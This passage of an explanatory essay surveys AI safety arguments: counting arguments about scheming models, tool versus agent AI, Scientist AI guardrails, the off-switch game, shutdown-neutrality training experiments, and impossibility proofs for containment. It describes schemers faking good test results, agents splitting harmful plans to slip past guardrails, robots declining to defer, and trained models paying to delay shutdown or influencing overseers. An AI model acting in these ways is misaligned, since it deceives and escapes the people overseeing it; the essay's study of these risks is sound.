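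Testing would expose a network that can't add, because it gets new problems wrong, but it would not expose a schemer that gives the right answers. A commenter on the essay argues that for an AI that knows it is in training, every goal is compatible with good results, because performing well is the best way to achieve any of them. Success on new problems then reveals little about which goal it has. The same commenter doubts that this describes current language models well, and accepts that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming of this kind is not a realistic possibility.

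Other defenders of counting give more weight to simpler goals instead of treating all goals as equally likely. But the simplest goal that fits the training might not be the one people want, and nobody knows exactly which kinds of simplicity training favours.

A forum post from 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain why the method of counting matters so much. The puzzle is to find the probability that a straight line drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one chooses the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if one chooses a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one chooses the line's midpoint at random within the circle. "At random" has no definite meaning until somebody says how to choose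 the line, and the same is true of choosing an AI's goals at random.

One reader replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any selection method that did not deliberately favour them. The post's author answered that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks that counting arguments provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how people actually train AI.

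The reader disagreed less than one might expect. He guessed that a superintelligent network with random settings would have less than a 1 in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly. He raised this to about 20% for a network that had learned from large amounts of existing data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. He admitted making up these numbers on the spot. Even so, almost all of the increase from practically zero to 50% came from training, so the two sides need to study training.

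### How much an easy safe design would change

Evidence that a safe design exists hardly affects these arguments. Counting arguments already allow for a few good possibilities among many bad ones, and MIRI's lemma assumes that people can build a friendly AI.

Evidence that ordinary training easily reaches safe designs is much more damaging. It would contradict the assumption that all rewards compatible with training are equally likely, show that the extra difficulty MIRI describes is small, and provide the further account that Carlsmith's hazy argument lacks. How damaging it is depends on whether an unsafe system could have produced the same evidence.

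Suppose that somebody thinks a new AI has a 50% chance of being safe, a 40% chance of having flaws that it would show, and a 10% chance of having flaws that it would hide. It then passes a set of safety tests. These figures are invented:

| Type of system | Chance before the tests | Chance of passing | Chance after it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 100% | 81% |
| Flawed, and shows it | 40% | 5% | 3% |
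| Flawed, and hides it | 10% | 100% | 16% |

The chance that the AI is unsafe falls from 50% to 19%, so the tests are worth running. But the chance that it is hiding something rises from 10% to 16%, and passing more tests of the same kind would raise it to nearly 17%. Reducing it would take evidence that a schemer could not fake, such as a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal workings, or reasons to think that training rarely produces schemers.

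Even with strong evidence that a typical system is safe, the chance that at least one of many systems is unsafe could be high. Suppose that training produces a safe system 99 times in 100, and that companies build 100 capable systems. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system is unsafe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the systems are so alike that they all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 1%, but a failure would affect all 100.

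## Designs proposed as safe and what their success would show

The counting arguments are about AI whose goals come from ordinary training. Several researchers have proposed special designs. Some would build AI that has no goals of its own. Others accept that an AI will have goals, but would make it unsure what people want, make it neutral about when people switch it off, or require a mathematical proof before it can act. If one of these designs works on capable AI, the feasibility claim is true, and systems built that way are no threat. It is less obvious what this would show about systems built in other ways.

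### Tools that advise people

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that he expected the institute's plan for a friendly superintelligence to go wrong. He imagined that the institute, now called MIRI, had built such an AI and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its friendliness. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if they switched it on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

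Karnofsky thought tools would be safer than agents. In his account, both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another.

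Karnofsky's tool would have no goals of its own, unlike an AI that people lock up and hope can't escape. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. He believed that general AI would probably take this form, since practically all existing software could. People could even use a tool to find out what an agent with a particular goal would do before building it.

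The essayist Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools at both getting things done and learning. The first claim rests mostly on delay. If a human overseer takes up half the time needed for each financial trade, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed of trading. Human judgement can also become a handicap. Human players working with chess programs once contributed a good deal to the pair's success, but from about 2007 the humans' mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

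An agent may learn more than a tool from the same resources because it can choose its own data, experiments and thinking time. Similarly, a medical trial that can stop once the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so it can do at least as well as the tool, and better where action helps.

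The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when action doesn't help, and it doesn't establish how large the agent's advantage is. Language models gained much of their ability by predicting text that they did not select, so the advantage in learning may be modest. The advantage in carrying out tasks is harder to doubt, because most people who ask a system how to do something want the task done.

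Gwern also questions how safe tools would be. People check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and its summary of a plan may leave out the one drawback that matters to them. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, describes another risk. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. The tool itself is one of those resources and may be the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. It could recommend this without wanting freedom or anything else.

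AI companies have largely chosen to build agents. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) notes that AI systems could already operate a computer by clicking and typing, and that early demonstrations had them filling out forms and ordering groceries. Companies build agents because their users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

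A successful tool AI would show that people can have much of the benefit of general intelligence without building an agent. Karnofsky thinks tool AI is feasible because programmers can separate the calculation from the action. If they can, however, anyone with access to the program can also put the action back, so the tool is safe only as long as its users don't do so.

### Services and scientists

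Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get superintelligent abilities from a growing collection of AI services rather than from a single agent. One service might translate documents while another designs proteins. Some services would help develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself.

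Unlike Karnofsky's tools, a service may act, but its safety comes from limits on its task, time and resources. An AI that designs proteins, with no information about its owners and no budget beyond its current job, is badly placed to take over anything, however good its designs are.

Drexler's proposal to provide AI as specialised services partly describes how businesses use AI today, since they buy it for particular jobs. It fits the underlying technology less well, because a single language model can translate, write programs and plan a holiday. The main objection is that somebody could connect enough services to make an agent, and might earn a lot of money by doing so. Drexler did not deny the danger. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying of concerns about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated". If his model succeeded, it would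 show that an economy could do without superintelligent agents, but not that nobody would build them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a more specific design for an AI without goals, called a Scientist AI. It would have two main parts. One would produce theories that might explain the available data, each with a probability, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities.

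Ordinary training teaches a language model to imitate what people write and then to give answers that people like. Learning to imitate people may give the model human aims such as self-preservation, and learning to please them may lead it to flatter or deceive its users. A Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence in its data as evidence about the world, including evidence about why somebody wrote it. If a thousand websites claimed that a pill cured baldness, it would consider both that the pill might work and that the websites might be selling it.

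Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail for AI agents. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a program would block the action if the probability was too high. This answers part of Gwern's objection, because companies could keep their agents and would only need to add the guardrail.

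The 2025 paper is a research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in the same year to carry it out. The plan faces at least two difficulties. A system without goals may still affect the world through its answers, just as a forecast that a bank will fail can cause its customers to withdraw their money. The guardrail also has to recognise harmful plans by agents that may be more intelligent than it is and may split a plan into steps that each look innocent.

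If the guardrail worked, its benefits would extend beyond the Scientist AI to badly designed agents, but only those whose owners used it. Some owners might leave it out because it slowed the agent down or blocked too many harmless actions.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell favours agents that try to satisfy people's preferences without knowing exactly what those preferences are. Researchers call this arrangement an assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues applied it to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

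Suppose a robot is considering an action on a human's behalf. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. The human knows which value is correct and will allow the action only if it is good.

| Robot's choice | Value if the action is good (60%) | Value if the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
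|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by letting the human decide, because an informed human will switch it off only when its action would do harm. A lightning strike, by contrast, is as likely to interrupt a good action as a bad one.

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proved a general version of this. If the human chooses rationally, the robot can never expect to gain by disabling its off switch. If the robot is also unsure whether its action would be good or bad, it expects to do strictly better by leaving the decision to the human. The result still holds when the robot is very confident, but the advantage shrinks.

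The philosopher Sven Neth illustrates this with a household robot, Rob, that might book a hotel for Alice. In one version, Rob assigns equal probability to every value from −10 to 90 that the booking could have for Alice. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Rob asks, there is a 90% chance that Alice approves, in which case the average value is 45, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking without asking.

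Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that such a small incentive can easily disappear. Perhaps the line is noisy and Rob might hear "yes" as "no", or the reverse. If this happens 2% of the time and Rob does whatever it hears, asking is worth

0.98 × 0.9 × 45 + 0.02 × 0.1 × (−5) = 39.68.

The second term covers the cases where Rob books the hotel even though Alice dislikes it, by 5 points on average. The total is less than 40, so Rob should book the hotel without asking. Deferring stops being worthwhile once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%.

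The robot in the table would keep deferring despite much more human error. If its human decided wrongly one time in five, deferring would still be worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 20 = 3.2, which is better than acting or switching off. A robot is therefore most likely to ignore people when it is confident that its plan is good. If that confidence is mistaken, this is also when people most need an off switch.

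Neth has another objection, which applies even if Rob hears perfectly. The argument for deferring resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off. The theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn something because the evidence could mislead it. Designers might want AI to be cautious in this way.

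Correct updating on large problems also requires more computation than any realistic computer can do, so a real AI would have to approximate it. A sufficiently advanced AI would know that it was approximating. Neth explains that any chance of updating incorrectly, however small, creates some situation in which the agent should refuse free information.

Neth concludes only that there is some situation in which an AI would not defer. This defeats a guarantee that AI will always defer, which is all his title claims to do, but a robot that deferred in nearly every case that mattered would still be a great improvement on one that never did. He also mentions that a robot rewarded for satisfying Alice might change her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy, a problem that no off switch would solve.

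The design remains mostly a mathematical model. Neth reports a referee's observation that nothing in the architecture of today's language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the game. Nobody knows how to make sure that a trained system aims at what is best for people and is unsure only about what that is.

If engineers could do this, they would have a capable AI with a reason of its own to accept correction. The theorem would not show that a machine with a different goal would accept it too. A paperclip maker that didn't care what Alice wanted would treat her reaching for the switch only as a reason to stop her.

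### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

Elliott Thornley's proposal is aimed at that machine. He expects companies to try to make AI that does what people want and to train it not to resist shutdown. He wants a simpler backup in case both attempts fail, which he worries could happen partly because both targets depend on complicated human judgements. For example, an AI can avoid shutdown by pleasing its users, which is its job, or by manipulating them, which counts as resistance.

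Thornley calls the whole course of an agent's existence, up to shutdown, a trajectory. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a good hour's work to a bad hour's work, but have no preference between any hour's work and any day's work. By "prefer" he means only that the agent reliably chooses one option over the other, so an agent that sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other has no preference between them.

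Such gaps are familiar from everyday life. In Thornley's example, he has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but he always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. If he valued pistachio and mint exactly equally, he would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. Most theories of rational choice assume that agents value two options equally whenever they have no preference between them. An agent like this with no preference between a longer and a shorter life would have a reason to resist shutdown if the longer life became even slightly better, and a reason to seek shutdown if the shorter one did.

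Thornley proves that under some further conditions an agent with these gaps will be neutral in a stronger sense: it will not accept worse results for any given length of run to change how long it is likely to run. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. A neutral agent that wanted paperclips would make as many as it could while it ran, but would not give up any paperclips to run for longer.

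One worry is that a clever agent with incomplete preferences might complete them to protect itself, because somebody could otherwise offer it a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but his reply requires only that an agent can do it.

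### How the training works

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained simple agents in this way. The agents move around small grids, collecting coins before their time runs out. In one grid, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time, or a coin worth 4 if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and, in either case, takes the most valuable coin it can reach.

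The researchers reward variety. An agent plays the same grid many times in a row without any memory of its earlier choices. On run number i, it receives

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where a is how many times it has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, c is the value of the coin and m is the most it could have collected at that length. Dividing by m means that the best short run and the best long run count equally.

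On the fifth run with two lengths, (i − 1)/k is 2. An agent that has chosen each length twice gets the full reward of 1 for the best coin. An agent that has chosen the longer length all four times gets 0.9², or 0.81, for choosing it again and about 1.23 for switching. The agent would do best to alternate between the lengths, but it can't remember which one it chose last, so its best policy is to choose at random.

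Cullen and her colleagues then tested the agents on 200 new grids. They measured neutrality on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means an even split between two lengths. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, while those trained for variety scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning method. An agent that chose one of two lengths 80% of the time would score 0.72, so the training worked well but not perfectly. The agents trained for variety also collected a larger share of the coins available in the time they had chosen, 0.74 compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The researchers suspect that choosing randomly kept these agents from memorising the training grids.

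A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In training, the models choose between options such as a good or bad policy memo, written in the normal time or with extra time. Training reduced Qwen's probability of choosing the options with extra time from 99.5% to 48.7%, and afterwards both models almost always avoided the bad memos.

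The more interesting test asked whether the models would pay to run longer, which they had never practised. In one question, the model is writing a speech for a mayor:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend effort on running longer | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

A model that maximizes expected score will spend the effort to run longer. A neutral model will not, because that effort would make the speech worse whether shutdown came early or late. Across 500 such questions, training reduced the average probability of spending the effort from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, each model was more likely than not to spend it on more than half of the questions. After training, this was true of almost none.

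These results are encouraging, but the models were far too weak to seriously resist shutdown. A probability of 23% or 30% would be alarming in an agent that faced the choice every day. Llama also learned something slightly different from what its trainers intended. It became reluctant to run longer even when doing so improved the speech at every length. In an earlier experiment, the training reduced how often a smaller model tried to influence a human overseer from 91% to 47%. The researchers acknowledge that making neutrality robust might be as hard as making AI share human preferences, in which case it would be a poor backup. They expect neutrality to be easier, because a trainer can measure how long an agent ran much more reliably than whether it acted well.

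### The price of neutrality

Thorstad, who doubts that AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, objects to what an agent loses through the training. He compares a neutral agent to someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. The person reasons that they will either go to jail or not, and that in both cases they will be richer if they haven't paid. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores that pressing the button would give it more time.

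In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 4. A neutral agent collects 4 half the time and 2 half the time, for an average of 3. If the larger coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent an average of 51. Cullen and her colleagues would still give the neutral agent the highest score for usefulness, because they compare what it collects only with the most it could have collected in the time it chose. They acknowledge that this is not the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

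Thorstad points out that there is no limit to how many coins the agent can lose. With two lengths, it never loses more than half of what it could have collected, but with ten lengths and nearly all the value in the longest, it could lose almost nine-tenths.

The grids probably exaggerate the loss in practical use. In them the agent chooses a length outright, whereas in the world nearly every plan leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown. Thornley shows that a neutral agent will then compare plans by how well they do at each length, without choosing at random between working and stopping. It would write the mayor's speech properly, but it would lose half a point of expected score by not securing more time, and it would suffer similar losses wherever effort to stay in operation would have improved its results.

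Whether the training is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely AI is to resist shutdown without it, so people who disagree about that risk will tend to disagree about the training too.

If Thornley's design worked on capable AI, an agent could have thoroughly bad goals and still let people turn it off. That would weaken the case that misaligned AI is a threat in a way that the other proposals do not, because misalignment alone would no longer imply that people couldn't stop the agent. They would still have to notice the problem before the damage was done. The design also covers only shutdown, and doesn't ensure that an agent will let people change its goals or will repair its own safety equipment.

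### A proof for each system

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, described the most demanding proposal, called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what people are unsure about. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Where certainty isn't possible, the proof may give an upper limit on the probability of failure.

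For an insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise affect a patient's blood sugar, and the specification might be that blood sugar never falls below a dangerous level. The verifier would have to show that no dose the pump could choose would break that rule. An untrusted AI could design the pump's controller and even write the proof, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

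The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded a research programme on the idea, called Safeguarded AI and directed by Dalrymple. Engineers have long been able to prove that some small programs meet their specifications. Doing the same for an AI that acts freely among people is far harder, because the world model has to cover everything that affects whether the AI's actions are safe.

Karnofsky's 2012 essay quotes a comment by Wei Dai that applies to any such proof. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers sometimes prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in its definition of security. Karnofsky adds that an AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that appears only after the AI has greatly changed its surroundings. In the insulin example, the proof would not protect a patient who took a drug missing from the AI's world model.

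These problems affect how ambitious a guarantee can be. Proving that an insulin pump is safe is plausible, but proving that a superintelligence running the economy is safe would face Goertzel's problem of defining safety mathematically. Narrow guarantees might still be very useful if people could get most of what they want from AI through narrow, verified products. Theorems about the limits of checking programs in general do not rule this out, because designers can choose programs they can check.

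A safety guarantee covers only the system it was proved for, under the conditions assumed in the proof. A verified AI at one laboratory would be no evidence that an unverified AI at another was safe. But it might make the second laboratory's decision to leave its AI unverified harder to excuse, because a regulator who knew that proofs were possible could reasonably demand one.

### What depends on adoption

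None of these proposals has yet produced a capable AI that is known to be safe. The coin-collecting agents could not cause a catastrophe whatever their goals, and the robot in the off-switch game exists only in theory. If one of the proposals did succeed, it would remove the threat from every system built correctly to that design, but systems built differently could still pose it.

The remaining risk depends on how many builders use the design. Suppose that ten companies each build a capable AI. An ordinary design has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and the new design has none. These figures are invented:

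| Companies using the safe design | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 10 | 0% |

Discovering the design does not lower the risk in the top row until a company uses it. When half the companies have adopted it, the risk is still 41%. When all but one have, the risk is 10%, unless the safe systems can somehow protect people from the unsafe one.

*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who can build an aligned general AI could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned one. The post concludes that this danger is present everywhere, so it is hardly an objection to a particular line of research. Even so, the success of that research would not show that the danger has passed.

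Karnofsky faced a version of the problem in 2012, when people told him that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that such a person would be ignoring common sense about safety, and so would not bother with a theory of friendliness either. By the same reasoning, that person would not bother with the tools Karnofsky proposed. He thought security was needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

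## Arguments that no safe design is possible

Nobody yet knows whether any of the proposed safe designs would work on capable AI. Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that no design could ever make capable AI safe.

The best-known argument comes from computability theory, which studies what computer programs can work out. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program could always tell whether a superintelligence was about to harm people, so no program could be relied on to contain one.

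### A test for harm and the halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes. A program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one, will finish only if Goldbach's conjecture, unresolved since 1742, is false. The halting problem is to write a program that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether that program would finish on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist.

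Alfonseca and colleagues show that a general test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose somebody has written Harm, a program that inspects any other program and its input, and always reports correctly whether running it would hurt people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. The aim is to find out whether T finishes when it runs on I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something that hurts people.
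4. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to hurt people. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step. HaltHarm therefore hurts people if and only if T finishes.
5. Use Harm to inspect HaltHarm. The result reveals whether T finishes.
6. This would work for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof does not require anyone to run HaltHarm, the program that runs T and then harms humans if T halts. Suppose T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and halts only if it finds one. Harm, the procedure that is supposed to detect dangerous programs, would then have to settle the conjecture to determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous.

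To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input and could take at least one action that harms people. A perfect controller would let it act whenever its action was harmless and stop it otherwise. Such a controller would have to include Harm, so nobody can build it.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a single test that is right about every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless.

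Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", programs that write the most symbols possible for their size before stopping. No general method identifies them. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 candidates of one small size were still unresolved. Three years later an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled that size. People can therefore decide particular cases with enough work, but the work required grows without limit as the programs get larger.

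The controller that the theorem rules out must also stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A controller that may block harmless actions is much easier to build. Airport staff who confiscate every large bottle of liquid don't need to work out which ones contain explosives. Similarly, a controller could block every program that came without a proof of harmlessness. If the proofs were sound, it would never let a harmful program through, but it would block many harmless ones. The theorem shows that any controller that never allows harm must sometimes block harmless actions.

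In a 2016 draft, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle, but in the published version they say this only of "total containment". They grant that people might reduce the error rate as far as they like, though never to zero. They also point out that people use their phones every day even though nobody has proved that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't settle that question.

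In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They explain the theorem by imagining an AI that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. The test is bound to be wrong about this AI, but engineers don't have to build it. They could start with components that have proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. They could make an unlimited number of AIs this way.

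The simplest example in the paper is a neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. It always finishes, and its input has a fixed length, so in principle somebody could check its output for every possible input. This is impossible in practice because an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has 2^1,000 possible values, a number with 302 digits.

Filtering the network's outputs takes less work. A second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The combined system's outputs then always meet the judge's criteria, whatever network is inside it.

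This guarantee has two weaknesses. An AI agent runs a model in a loop that might never end, so there may be no final output to judge. Steps that are approved separately may also be harmful together. Melo and colleagues would therefore force every agent to stop after a limited number of steps. They acknowledge that this would only let a computer determine, in principle, whether an AI is aligned, and would not make it aligned.

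The other weakness is that Melo and colleagues assume the judge already exists and captures human values. Writing a program that recognised every output people would regret would require solving most of the alignment problem, so their result is better evidence that verification is possible than that safe AI is possible.

Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this kind of solution. Engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence that helped with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, which would make it far too complex for such methods to verify. The theorem does not establish this. It is a judgement about what useful AI requires, and it may be true, but supporters of guaranteed safe AI rely on it being wrong.

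### The difference between full control and safety

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues more broadly, using arguments and evidence from several fields, that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He also notes that nobody has formally proved that they can. The lack of a proof is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that control is impossible.

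An AI that people can't fully control might still be safe. Manuel Alfonseca, interviewed by Yuan (2021), expects that people will be unable to fully control even an AI that is only as intelligent as they are, and asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, yet most people never kill anyone. Partial control can also prevent harm, since parents can usually keep a toddler out of the road even though they can't fully control the child.

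These comparisons are only mildly reassuring because, unlike a toddler, a superintelligence would not be weaker than the people trying to control it. But they do show that incomplete control is compatible with safety. Yampolskiy's argument would rule out every safe design only with the added premise that any gap in human control will eventually lead to catastrophe.

### Fallible safeguards and growing power

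Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, try to supply a reason of that kind without relying on computability. Their larger aim is to argue that safety measures can make an eventual failure worse. Along the way, they describe three obstacles to making safety improve as fast as the danger grows:

- **Bottlenecks.** Every safeguard depends at some point on people or equipment that can fail, such as the programmer who writes the monitoring code or the switch that cuts the power. There is a realistic limit to how reliable these can be.
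- **The perfection barrier.** Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye more than ten times as hard again. Safety requires this sort of precision, but a powerful system can do great damage without aiming at anything.
- **Fluctuation.** AI may help people make AI safer, but it will not always help at the right time. If Superman and Lex Luthor are both growing stronger, Luthor needs to be ahead only briefly to cause a disaster, even if Superman is usually the stronger.

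A system can be more reliable than any of its parts if its safeguards fail independently, because when one fails, another may still work. Limits on the reliability of individual safeguards are therefore most worrying where the safeguards share a weakness, as several of the cheaper alignment techniques seem to.

The dartboard analogy fits a guard who has to catch every escape attempt by a hostile AI, but it fits much less well if the AI has no wish to escape, since there are then no attempts to catch. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne could reply that fallible people would still have to give the AI its goals, and might get them wrong. But getting the goals right once and keeping them right is a different task from catching a new attack every day.

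Fluctuation is dangerous if safety and danger are closely matched, but danger probably won't overtake safety if safety is far ahead and its lead is growing. The argument therefore needs evidence about the size of the lead, and the paper offers analogies rather than measurements.

### How small risks add up

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues add that humanity has to survive for thousands of years, over which small risks accumulate. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% a year. The chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years is then 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of a catastrophe.

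| Risk each year | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Keeping the total risk below 5% over 3,000 years would require an annual risk below about 1 in 58,000. A system that most engineers would be proud of could easily have a higher annual risk than this.

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. If it instead starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the total probability of catastrophe never exceeds about 18%. If it halves every ten years, the total is only about 2%. If it doubles every century, there is a 50% chance of catastrophe within 300 years. Cappelen and colleagues expect the danger to grow as AI becomes more powerful, and think new abilities will repeatedly appear before anyone knows how to make them safe. An optimist might expect the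 risk to fall as people gain experience, and the calculation doesn't settle which view is right.

It also assumes that the risk in each year is independent of the risk in other years. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the world's AI designs carry no risk, and a 10% chance that they share a flaw with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The risk in the first year is still 0.1% (10% of 1%). But the cumulative risk over 1,000 years reaches only 10%, because a catastrophe can happen only if the flaw exists. Each year without a catastrophe would also be evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this when they write that small risks tend to accumulate if they are "not perfectly correlated".

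The 63% figure is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast, but it does show that a claim of safety needs to specify a period. A design with a constant 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe would probably avoid one for a human lifetime, but probably not for a millennium. The same is true of nuclear weapons or anything else with a constant risk of destroying humanity, so the argument supports reducing such risks over time more than it supports particular pessimism about AI.

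### Pessimists who do not ask for proof

Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, say they are not claiming that we need provably safe AI. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their book, they explain that they think a proof that a superintelligence would be good is probably impossible even in principle, because any proof about the real world depends on assumptions that may be false. In their example, a proof might show that no program can alter a certain cell of a computer's memory without writing to it. But in an attack called rowhammer, a program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance alters the protected one.

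They also say that they approve of justified risks and would not insist on proof even if it were available. They claim that superintelligence built with anything like present knowledge would predictably kill everyone. They compare humanity to passengers in a car heading for a cliff, for whom faulty seatbelts are irrelevant.

The complaint Goertzel heard in 2010 demanded a proof of friendliness, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not. Replying that nobody can prove a bridge safe is a good answer to the older complaint, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares. The computability theorem also gives their view little support, because it would be just as true if nearly every AI were friendly.

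### What would follow if safe design were impossible

If somebody proved that no design for capable AI is safe, even with outside checks, the risk would depend mainly on whether people build capable AI. Alfonseca told Yuan that if nobody ever creates general AI, his theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise".

The alignment fan in *AI Survival Stories* puts the chance of destruction at 21.6%, but that figure would rise to 72% if neither alignment nor oversight could succeed. Humanity would then survive only if the science proved too hard (10%) or, failing that, if humanity banned the research (20%), which makes the chance of destruction 0.9 × 0.8.

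The proof might also make a ban more likely, but the chance of a ban would have to rise from 20% to 76% to bring the risk back down to 21.6%. Cappelen and colleagues consider bans as strict as outlawing programming languages. They think a ban faces several obstacles, beginning with the lack of agreement that AI threatens humanity's existence. A proof could help build that agreement, but it would do less to reduce the commercial temptation to build powerful AI or to keep a ban in force for thousands of years.

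### An AI that could not align its successor

If safe design is impossible, that might reduce the danger of an AI improving itself until nobody can stop it, a scenario found in many accounts of catastrophe. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, gives the usual reason to expect self-improvement, which is that greater intelligence would help with almost any goal.

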